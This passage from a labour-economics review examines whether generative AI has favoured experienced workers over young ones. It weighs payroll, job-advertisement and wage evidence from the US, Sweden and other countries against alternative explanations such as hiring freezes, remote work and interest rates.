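The study found "no comparable gap" for older workers, whom it calls experienced. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles. In the less exposed quintiles, growth ranged from 5% to 16% across age groups.

### What the figures show about older workers

The table compares employment growth in the most exposed quintile with growth in the least exposed, in percentage points. It covers only employers with records going back to 2018 and leaves out the middle quintiles, so the figure for the youngest workers differs slightly from 19%. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

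| Age | Gap in growth | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap adjusted for education (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 | −25.0 to −10.8 | −9.1 (5.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 | −11.3 to +1.7 | −4.5 (5.1) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 | −7.3 to +4.5 | −1.5 (5.1) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 | −6.0 to +6.2 | +1.3 (4.8) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 | −3.2 to +9.4 | 0.0 (4.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 | −6.6 to +4.8 | −2.9 (3.4) |

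For workers aged 50 and over, the estimate is −0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.9. The 95% confidence interval therefore means that, between 2022 and 2026, their employment in the most exposed occupations could have grown anywhere from 6.6 points less to 4.8 points more than in the least exposed ones. "No comparable gap" means that older workers did not have a loss as large as the one among 22- to 25-year-olds, but they may still have had a loss of 5%, and the data don't show that they gained. The gain of 3.1 points for workers aged 41 to 49 is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

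The evidence of a gain is stronger in the second most exposed quintile, which contains sales managers, financial managers and lawyers. Employment of 41- to 49-year-olds there grew 6.5 points faster than in the least exposed quintile (standard error 3.0). For workers aged 50 and over, the difference was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. Many of these jobs are management posts, so the gain for people in their forties may reflect rank more than age. After the adjustment for education, that gain shrinks to 3.5 points and is no longer statistically significant.

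The group aged 50 and over covers people up to 69, so a gain for people in their early fifties could offset a loss for people in their sixties without either appearing in the table.

### Where older workers did better

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which divides conversations with AI into automating and augmenting ones, to estimate how each kind of use, and total use, related to employment growth in an occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew 9.8 points less in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The link weakened with age and was close to zero for people over 40.

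Augmenting use, in which people work through problems with AI instead of handing them over, showed the opposite age pattern. Each additional standard deviation of such use was associated with 2.4 points more growth at ages 41 to 49 and 1.5 points more at 50 and over, with no clear difference for young workers. Newer usage data gave almost the same figures, 2.4 and 1.4. Of all the payroll results, this one best fits the grey-beard claim, because older workers did better where augmenting use was more common.

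In the March 2025 usage data, however, employment of workers aged 50 and over grew 3.7 points less for each additional standard deviation of total AI use. Their employment would therefore have grown about 2.2 points less in an occupation one standard deviation above average on both augmenting and total use than in an average occupation. The estimate from the newer data is larger, at 5.1 points less growth, but its standard error of 7.3 points makes it too imprecise to show the direction of the relationship. The occupations with high shares of augmenting use also include registered nurses and general maintenance workers, and AI is unlikely to have kept older people employed in those jobs.

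Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had a language model score 7,514 job titles on how much each relies on codified and on tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but this link was no longer significant after they adjusted for the share of graduates. Mid-career and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, and that link remained after the adjustment.

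This fits the grey-beard claim, but it would also fit if AI had done nothing for veterans. Mechanics and counsellors rely on tacit knowledge, and AI can do little of their work. Their numbers could grow because people need more repairs and counselling. A better test would compare occupations equally exposed to AI that differ in how much tacit knowledge they require.

Base pay changed much less than employment did, so for now these differences are mainly in who has a job.

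### Objections to the American results

The gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI predates ChatGPT. Office work suffered less than in-person work during the pandemic, and between 2018–19 and mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. That relative level has since fallen by about 30 points. A sceptic could argue that much of the fall is just the end of a boom.

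Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had already unwound by November 2022. The first 13 points of the fall returned exposed occupations to their old position, and the next 17 took them below it. If the fall had only reversed the boom, it should have stopped at the old level, but it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked. This is a good answer to the argument about the boom, but a weaker one to the argument that a slower decline began earlier for some other reason. Frank and colleagues, whom they cite, found that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT.

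Education is a more serious problem. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs partly means comparing graduates with non-graduates. At ages 22 to 25, adjusting for education halves the gap to 9.1 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because formal education mostly teaches the codified knowledge that AI is good at. If so, the unadjusted gap is closer to the truth. The adjusted gap is closer if recent graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept the two figures as the ends of a range.

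Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extended to workers as old as 30.

Remote work is another possible cause, since beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records and found instead that the link grew stronger. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences between the two data sets. Another possible reason is that they identified junior recruits by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a measure of each role's seniority. Remote work also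 cannot easily explain why the employment gap appears in jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 points.

The pattern is much weaker in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap at ages 22 to 25 was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

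Part of the difference may come from the survey itself, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024. Without the weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's. ADP's sample overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations, and it includes only employers that survived the whole period. The 19% shortfall probably describes those employers better than the country as a whole.

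Comparing occupations within the same employer also weakens the result. The gap for the most exposed quintile falls to about 7%, and to about 5% among larger employers, where it is no longer statistically significant. The within-employer estimates for older workers are small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they do not regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive.

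### Older workers after earlier recessions

Public data conflict on mid-career workers. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used a monthly household survey and government records that count jobs by industry, state and age. In the survey, employment of people aged 30 to 49 rose by about 9% in the most exposed occupations and about 4% in other occupations by 2025–26. In the industry records, employment of people aged 35 to 44 rose by about 2% in the most exposed industries and about 7% elsewhere. That last difference is slightly more than twice its standard error.

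The two sources define exposure differently. An accountant at a building company, for example, has an exposed occupation but works in a less exposed industry. The age groups and periods also differ a little. Still, someone could cite the survey to show that AI favours people in mid-career, or the industry records to show the opposite.

The industry records cover the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Meng and Chen sorted industries by their current exposure to AI and measured how employment changed during and after each recession. The figures are changes in log employment multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage changes when small.

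| Group | 2001 to early 2004 | 2008 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Young workers' gap minus older workers' gap | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row shows how much worse young workers did in exposed industries, minus the same comparison for older workers. The figure is nearly the same in all three periods, two of which came before generative AI. So falling employment among junior workers, alongside steadier employment among older ones, is not unique to AI.

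But the recent period was not a recession, and older workers' employment grew. Meng and Chen compared the recent period with 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2007–09 recession and found it well beyond the usual range, so something unusual seems to have happened to young workers. It is less certain that AI exposure is the reason, because when Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure among industries in the same broad sector, they got a result at least as large about 12% of the time.

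In 2001, workers aged 35 to 44 did about as well in exposed industries as elsewhere, and in 2008–09 they did slightly better. This time they did worse. The differences are small and uncertain, but if AI had made these workers much more valuable to exposed industries, one would expect them to have done better there than elsewhere.

### Sweden and other countries

Sweden has better records than the United States because employers there report everyone on their payroll to the tax authority each month. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used these reports to compare, within each employer, the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest. A company-wide expansion or hiring freeze therefore does not distort the comparison.

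By the first half of 2025, employment in exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to other occupations among workers aged 22 to 25, and by 4.9% among those aged 26 to 30. The falls were much smaller at higher ages, down to 0.4% among those aged 41 to 49. Among workers over 50, employment rose by 1.3%.

The small gain of 1.3% for older workers may not be due to AI at all. Exposed occupations were already gaining workers over 50 before ChatGPT, by about 0.3 percentage points every half-year. If this had continued for the next six half-years, the gain would have been 1.9%, which is more than the actual gain. Lodefalk and colleagues advise caution about the result, and in a later article for ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues add that the gain depends on how they measure exposure. The earlier trend for the youngest workers was very slightly upward, so it can't explain their decline.

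Among older workers in Sweden, changes in employment also differed between men and women. On average over the period after ChatGPT's release, employment in exposed occupations rose by 1.6% among men over 50, hardly changed among women over 50, and fell by 0.9% among women aged 41 to 49. When Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted the figures to give women the same mix of exposed occupations as men, the decline among women aged 41 to 49 disappeared and the gain among women over 50 rose to 1.1%.

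This is likely because more of these women work in administration and customer service. Much of what a payroll administrator knows after 25 years is a set of written rules, so AI would have less tacit knowledge to complement than it would with an equally experienced software developer.

Swedish law may also explain the difference between young and old. Employers who cut jobs must generally dismiss the most recent recruits first, so long-serving workers tend to keep their jobs whether or not AI has made them more valuable. The rule applies to exposed and less exposed occupations alike, so it can't explain by itself why the young lost more ground in exposed ones. But if the need for exposed work falls for any reason, recent recruits are the first to lose their jobs. Because the rule protects workers by tenure rather than age, a 55-year-old who joined last year would be among the first dismissed.

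Results differ between Sweden and Finland. Kauhanen and Rouvinen used a very similar method in Finland and found no comparable decline among the young. Lodefalk and colleagues tried to reproduce the Finnish result by giving their Swedish sample Finland's mix of industries and occupations and using the Finnish measure of exposure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that Finnish employers may have adopted less AI, or that vocational training may lead young Finns into less exposed jobs.

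According to Meng and Chen, Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish data on which workplaces had adopted AI and found no decline in early-career employment tied to adoption. In France, Palladino and colleagues found that employers gave fewer permanent contracts to young people in highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of them. Young workers who already had such contracts had therefore become more secure, while those without one had fewer openings.

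The OECD (2026) reports that people aged 55 to 64 accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the average employment rate across its 38 mostly rich member countries between early 2024 and early 2026, while the rate for people under 25 fell. This is weak evidence that AI favours experience, because employment among people aged 55 to 64 has been rising for two decades and the figures include builders and bus drivers as well as office workers. The gap in unemployment between young graduates and the rest of the working-age population has also been widening since before the pandemic in every country the OECD analysed. The OECD concludes that language models have so far played only a limited part in young people's difficulties.

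### How a hiring freeze can make incumbents look favoured

Older workers' share of employment can rise without any employer deciding that they are worth more. Suppose a company has 20 workers aged 22 to 25 and 80 older ones. In a normal year, it hires five people aged 22, five of its young workers turn 26, two older workers retire and three more leave for other jobs, so both age groups stay the same size.

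Now suppose the company stops hiring for a year. Five young workers still turn 26 and nobody replaces them, so the young group shrinks from 20 to 15. Other companies have stopped hiring too, so only one older worker leaves for another job. The older group gains five people through birthdays and loses three in all, so it grows from 80 to 82. Employment has fallen by 25% among the young and risen by 2.5% among the old, although the company has dismissed nobody and made no judgement about the value of experience.

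Most of the evidence suggests that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In the ADP records, the decline came from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left their employers also fell, by at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. In Sweden, the change in departures among the young was only about a quarter as large as the fall in hiring. For the United States, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* that the main cause was a drop in people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, not layoffs.

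In Meng and Chen's results, how much hiring and departures each contribute to young workers' relative decline in employment depends partly on which recruits are counted. If they count only recruits who are still on the payroll at the end of the quarter, weaker hiring contributes more to the decline than departures do. If they count every recruit, including someone who starts in January and leaves in February, departures contribute far more. The net change is the same either way. A fall in lasting jobs for recruits may therefore be recorded as weaker hiring under one method and as departures under the other.

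Employers in Europe have also kept staff for reasons unrelated to AI. After the pandemic, when labour was scarce and replacing people was expensive, many kept their workers even when they expected output to fall. The OECD finds that this practice has become less common, but is still more common than before the pandemic in two-thirds of the EU countries it studied. It protects people who already have jobs, who are older on average than those looking for their first.

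A general hiring freeze could also hurt young workers most in jobs exposed to AI, because these jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that employers cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this would explain, and that a similar gap appears at ages 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. This suggests that the freeze is deeper in exposed jobs, but it doesn't show that employers want older workers more than before.

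If hiring stays low, the shortfall should gradually reach higher ages, because someone whom no company hired at 24 is also missing from the payroll at 28. This may partly explain why the Swedish decline at ages 26 to 30 started later than the decline among the youngest workers and is now almost as large. Lodefalk and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with AI displacing workers at progressively higher ages, but the data would look much the same if the people who weren't hired had simply grown older.

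If employers were hiring more older workers from outside, that would be better evidence that they value experience more than older workers keeping their jobs is. In the ADP records, however, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 in every age group, in both the jobs most exposed to AI and those least exposed. A hiring freeze protects a 55-year-old accountant who already has a job, but if her employer closes, she has to look for work while companies are hiring fewer people her age as well as fewer graduates.

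## Job postings and firm staffing by seniority

Online résumés and job advertisements provide more information than payroll records about employees' seniority and what employers are looking for. They show that companies adopting AI cut back on junior employees, and that by 2026 American employers were advertising more senior jobs. It is much less clear whether AI increased employers' demand for experienced workers.

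### Staffing at companies that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the LinkedIn résumés of 65 million workers to follow staffing at 281,000 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work. The 10,433 firms (3.7%) that qualified had 16% of the jobs.

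Junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms until the end of 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been rising faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, and its growth did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. Adopters seem to have kept adding senior staff much as they would have without AI.

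Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell mainly because they hired less, taking on about four fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80% from an average of 5.06, but that average seems to cover all firms, most of them small. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their fall was probably closer to 25%.

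In adopters' job advertisements, the tasks most exposed to AI also became less common for juniors but not for seniors, although the decline for juniors is only marginally significant. Tasks that had mostly belonged to seniors did not move into junior jobs. Catrinescu's forecast that companies would eventually give seniors' work to juniors who use AI had therefore not begun to come true by early 2025.

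Adopters are hard to compare with other firms because they were larger, with 546 employees on average compared with 108, and about half were in information or professional services. Anything else that affected large technology and consulting firms after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger address part of this problem by comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and allowing separate trends for juniors and seniors in each industry. The fall is still about 9%. But these methods would not remove the effect of something that hurt juniors more at adopters than at other firms in the same industry, such as more remote work.

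The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the decline, because fewer than one in ten of the eventual adopters had advertised for an integrator when junior employment began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. Another possibility is that such firms were cutting junior jobs for some other reason and adopted AI later. A second test supports the AI explanation. When Hosseini and Lichtinger align firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement, junior employment shows no relative decline in the two years before that date and is about 8% lower two years after it.

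### The rise in senior advertisements

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US advertisements for senior jobs rose by 14.7% in the year to May 2026, while those for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5%. Senior jobs still made up only about 14% of advertisements, compared with 40% for mid-level jobs and 46% for entry-level ones, so the number of entry-level advertisements fell by about twice as much as the number of senior ones rose.

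Job postings at all three levels had moved in much the same way for several years, until senior postings surged ahead in early 2026.

In technology, the mix of seniority levels in job advertisements had been changing for longer. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share rose by 9 percentage points. The mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one, partly because few advertisements were for entry-level jobs to begin with. By early 2026, 69.3% of advertisements for software developers were for senior jobs and 4.5% were for entry-level jobs.

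### The squeeze on mid-level workers

Indeed usually classes jobs requiring two to four years' experience as mid-level and those requiring five or more as senior. A developer with three years' experience is therefore looking for mid-level jobs, the part of the market that has shrunk most, while one with eight years can apply for senior jobs, which have grown in number.

Job advertisements that specify years of experience show the same shift. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the share of technology advertisements asking for at least five years of experience rose from 37% to 42% between mid-2022 and mid-2025. The share asking for two to four years fell from 46% to 40% (Zillman, 2026, *How AI and 'experience creep' are making it harder for new graduates*).

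Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, calls this "experience creep" and attributes it partly to a weak job market, where employers have plenty of applicants and can ask for more experience. Zillman adds that technology companies can then hire experienced people at entry-level pay. If that is the main reason, the jobs themselves may not have changed. Alternatively, AI may now do the self-contained tasks that companies used to give to people with a few years' experience. Advertisements for senior jobs would increase in both cases, but only the second would suggest that AI has changed which workers companies need.

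The squeeze should pass for workers who keep their jobs, since someone who had three years' experience in 2024 has five in 2026. It is much worse for people who lose their jobs at three years, because they can't easily get two more years of experience.

In May 2026, people with at least ten years' work experience sent 66% of the applications for senior jobs and 49% of those for mid-level jobs, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. A developer with six years' experience will therefore usually compete with people who have many more.

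### Why experienced applicants still struggle

Among people with at least ten years' work experience, 49% of applications in May 2026 went to entry-level jobs and 12% to senior ones. These shares had been fairly stable for two years, which suggests they are not a sign of desperation. Indeed Hiring Lab points out that many occupations, such as teacher's aide or long-haul truck driver, offer little chance of promotion, so people apply for entry-level jobs throughout their careers. Senior jobs received 26% of this group's applications in technology and professional services, and 4% in healthcare.

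Indeed's percentages also imply that each senior advertisement drew a little over a third as many applications as each entry-level one, so competition for senior jobs is not especially strong on average. Many experienced people still have difficulty because few of these jobs are in their own line of work.

British figures suggest that demand for senior workers can be limited to certain occupations, which doesn't help experienced workers in others. Anghel (2026), in *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says*, reports that total vacancies were about 10% lower in mid-2026 than in January 2025. Advertisements for software developers were up 14%, largely because of senior jobs and jobs directly linked to AI, while vacancies in accounting and marketing had fallen by at least 10%.

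Senior job advertisements can also grow from a low level and still be fewer than before. American advertisements for software developers were 29% below their pre-pandemic level in spring 2026. If the senior share rose from 60% to 69% over the same period, then for every 100 advertisements before the pandemic, including 60 for senior jobs, there would be 71 in spring 2026, including 49 for senior jobs.

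Older applicants may also lose these jobs to younger ones, since a 29-year-old can have the five years' experience that senior jobs on Indeed usually require.

### Did junior and senior hiring really diverge?

Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that AI had little to do with the weak job market for junior workers. Both work at Google, which sells AI, but their data come from Lightcast, a company that collects job postings. They examined 238 million US postings from September 2019 to August 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, postings peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Junior and senior postings then fell roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilised sooner.

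They attribute the decline to rising interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began increasing in March 2022. About 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed occupations. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than AI does, but they explain less well why young workers fared so much worse than older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap in payroll data after adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity.

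In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found no clear divergence between junior and senior job advertisements in exposed occupations. In a study of 110 economies cited by Rost and Stephany, Ando and colleagues found that advertisements for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs.

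Other studies found a divergence between junior and senior roles. Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) links an extra 10 percentage points of AI exposure to an 11% fall in demand for entry-level roles and a 7% rise for other roles. The choice of data supplier can't fully explain why some studies find a divergence. Revelio also supplied the résumés that Hosseini and Lichtinger used, but Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used Lightcast data and found that junior vacancies for software developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones, more than in related technical occupations. A divergence in software could easily disappear in an average over all exposed occupations.

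Employment can also fall by different percentages when job postings for juniors and seniors fall by the same percentage. Suppose a firm with 220 juniors and 320 seniors normally hires 15 of each every quarter. It cuts both kinds of hiring by 25%, and departures stay the same. After six quarters, it has 10% fewer juniors and 7% fewer seniors than it would have had without the cut. The firm's headcounts and hiring are close to those of an average adopter in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, where junior employment fell by about 9% relative to senior employment. An equal cut in hiring would therefore explain about a third of that difference.

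### Remote work as an alternative explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. Most jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and exposure to AI and to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. The study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

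When analyzed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict that employers will hire fewer juniors. A rise of two standard deviations in either is associated with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and of around 3 points in the share of job advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

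Their model treats a junior as an investment. In simplified notation, a junior's value to the company is

V = (y − w + λS) / (r + λ + d)

Suppose a junior's yearly output minus the cost of supervision, y, is $40,000, their pay, w, is $50,000, and the value of a trained senior, S, is $100,000. Juniors become seniors at a yearly rate λ of 0.25 and leave at a rate d of 0.2, and the interest rate r is 0.05. The junior costs more than they produce, but is worth $30,000 to the company because they may become a senior. If remote work adds $5,000 a year to the cost of supervision and lowers λ to 0.2, that value falls to about $11,000. Small frictions can therefore make juniors much less attractive to hire. AI could have the same effect by reducing y, so a fall in junior hiring isn't enough to tell whether remote work or AI is responsible.

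Working away from teammates appears to slow learning. Emanuel and colleagues, whom Lambert and Schindler cite, found that software engineers who sat near their teammates got 18.3% more feedback, and that younger and newer engineers benefited most. They also estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

When two measures overlap this much, the estimated effect of the more accurate one tends to include the effect of the other. Lambert and Schindler concluded from simulations that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that employers that had actually offered remote work in 2021–22 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar employers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, got the opposite result from payroll data. Remote work is a serious rival to AI as an explanation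 and may well account for much of the decline before 2025, but it has not been shown to account for all of it.

If remote work is the main cause, employers may prefer experienced people because they need less supervision and training. That advantage would shrink if companies called staff back to the office or learned to train beginners remotely, regardless of how good AI became.

### Start-ups built around AI

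New companies can choose their staff without having to dismiss anyone, so they may show more clearly whom employers want to work with AI. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller, and their shares of entry-level workers and of managers were each roughly 15% lower. The entry-level share was about four percentage points lower and the senior share correspondingly higher, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

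An AI start-up can have a higher share of senior staff than an ordinary start-up and still employ fewer senior people. By these figures, an ordinary start-up with 20 employees would have about 5 entry-level workers and 15 others. The matching AI start-up would have 15 employees, with 3 or 4 at entry level and 11 or 12 above it. It also has less use for veterans whose main skill is managing others. Fortune (2026) reports that staff at these AI start-ups are more often men with advanced degrees and prestigious former employers.

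Total employment of senior people could still grow if AI led to more start-ups. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups founded before ChatGPT. Those whose work was fully exposed to AI cut employment by about 8%, mostly among juniors and people who carried out others' plans. But more new companies formed in the industries and states most exposed to AI, so total start-up employment there hardly changed. The share of senior and managerial jobs rose by 0.5 percentage points, a small gain for experienced workers.

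### Weaknesses of job advertisements as evidence

Most job advertisements don't state how many years' experience the employer wants. In April 2024, only about 30% of American advertisements on Indeed did, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Researchers therefore have to use software to infer the seniority of most jobs from the text, and each study separates junior from senior jobs differently.

| Source | What it counts | Junior or entry-level | Senior |
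|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Employees | The lowest two of seven levels | Associate level and above |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Advertisements | Usually 0–1 year's experience | Usually five years or more |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Advertisements | Software's reading of the title and description | The same |
| Lambert and Schindler | Advertisements (they also count hires) | No more than three years required | More than three years required |

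A 27-year-old associate counts as senior in the first row and might count as mid-level in the second. The seniority levels in the first row are also based partly on workers' ages, so they do not fully separate seniority from age.

When staff at Indeed checked a sample of its labels by hand, about 95% were right. A steady error rate would not create a trend, but a change in how employers write advertisements could. For example, if more employers used AI to write them and it tended to mention strategy, the software might label more jobs as senior even though the work hadn't changed.

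The work in a job can also change while its label stays the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured how many of the tasks in 9.4 million job advertisements AI could speed up. From late 2023, this exposure fell, and about 39% of the fall came from changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job at the same level. They also found that senior jobs were more exposed on average than junior ones, which doesn't fit the common assumption that AI mainly does junior work.

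The number of advertisements can also differ from the number of hires, because a company may fill a job without advertising it, hire several people through one advertisement, or advertise a job and hire nobody. Indeed's count is of advertisements live on an average day, so it rises when jobs take longer to fill. If companies advertised the same number of senior jobs as before but took 46 days to fill each one instead of 40, the count would rise by 15%, about as much as it did in the year to May 2026.

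## Wage data on the return to experience

If AI has made experience more valuable, employers should be paying more for it. Pay data provide only weak evidence that they are. In jobs exposed to AI, pay has mostly held up better for experienced workers than for beginners, but there is little sign that AI has raised experienced workers' pay.

### The Dallas Fed analysis

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026), Scott Davis argues that returns to experience are rising in occupations exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment in computer systems design had fallen 5%, but average weekly pay had risen 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. If AI were only replacing workers, pay should have fallen too. Davis suggests that the same textbook task can be the expert part of a graduate's job and the routine part of a veteran's.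 By the logic of Autor and Thompson's model, automating that task could then hurt the graduate and help the veteran.

To test this, Davis calculated the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn entry-level ones, for each of 205 occupations. The median was 40%. Fast-food cooks and ticket agents had premiums below 10%, while lawyers and credit analysts had premiums above 100%.

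AI exposure alone had no relationship with wage growth since 2022. Davis then allowed the relationship to depend on the premium. In simplified form, the regression is

g = a + bE + cEP

where g is annual wage growth, E is AI exposure in standard deviations and P is the experience premium in per cent. One extra standard deviation of exposure therefore goes with b + cP points of extra growth. Davis puts this at −0.28 points for a premium of zero and −0.05 points for a premium of 40%, so b is −0.28 and c is 0.23/40, or 0.00575. The effect reaches zero at a premium of 0.28/0.00575, or about 49%. At the 90th percentile of premiums it is about +0.2 points. The break-even figure assumes that the relationship is a straight line, as the regression does. If exposure only began to help at premiums above 70%, this method wouldn't reveal it.

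The median premium is below the break-even point, so in more than half of the occupations, greater AI exposure is associated with slightly slower wage growth. The estimate at the median is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even at the 90th percentile, the gain on a $100,000 salary is about $200 a year.

The premium comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Modeled Wage Estimates*, which sort jobs into entry and experienced levels by the knowledge, independence, outside contacts and physical demands they involve, not by workers' years of experience. A 32-year-old who sets a team's objectives would probably count as experienced, and a 58-year-old who processes invoices by a fixed procedure as entry-level.

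### How average pay can rise without a raise

Davis compared the growth of average pay in occupations with high and low premiums. He did not test whether the premiums themselves had grown. As with Autor and Thompson's figures, the averages can also rise because low-paid workers leave.

In 2023, American accountants and auditors earned about $30 an hour at entry level and $63 at the experienced level. If a company has four accountants at the lower rate and six at the higher, their average pay is $49.80. If two of the entry-level accountants leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises 10% to $54.75, though the remaining eight earn the same as before.

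This effect is larger in occupations with higher premiums. Where juniors and seniors earn the same, losing juniors doesn't change the average at all.

In an occupation with an 83% premium, where 30% of workers are at entry level, average pay rises by 0.2% if the entry-level share falls by 0.4 percentage points. A decline in junior hiring would therefore make average pay grow faster in exposed occupations with high premiums, even if employers valued experience no more than before. This is the pattern Davis found.

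The loss of junior workers probably doesn't explain all of the pay growth in computer systems design. If the 5% of jobs that disappeared had paid half the industry's average, losing them would have raised that average by only 2.6%, but the industry's pay grew 9 percentage points more than pay nationally.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes wage estimates every year and has grouped them into entry and experienced levels since the 2021 edition. Researchers could use these estimates to check whether the pay gap between the two levels has widened, though changes in who works at each level could distort the answer.

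### Base pay in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records to follow people who stayed with the same employer, so the loss of junior workers couldn't inflate average pay. Among those who stayed, average base pay after inflation grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, and not only for the young. The differences were small, but one would expect the opposite pattern if AI were raising experienced workers' pay.

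Starting pay gives the claim slightly more support. For older recruits, it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, while for young recruits it had no obvious relationship with exposure. Employers may have been paying more for the same experience. They may also have been recruiting older people into more demanding jobs, or choosing stronger candidates because they were hiring fewer people.

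Across all workers, trends in base pay differed little by age or AI exposure. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations where exposure is high. If a senior engineer with a $160,000 salary has a share award raised from $60,000 to $80,000, total pay rises by 9% but base pay doesn't change. Salaries also adjust slowly, so a change in the value of experience might not have reached them yet.

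### What each extra year is worth

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) estimated the return to experience, or how much an extra year of experience adds to pay, before and after ChatGPT's release. They used Americans' earnings in a government household survey from 2018 to June 2026, and compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter.

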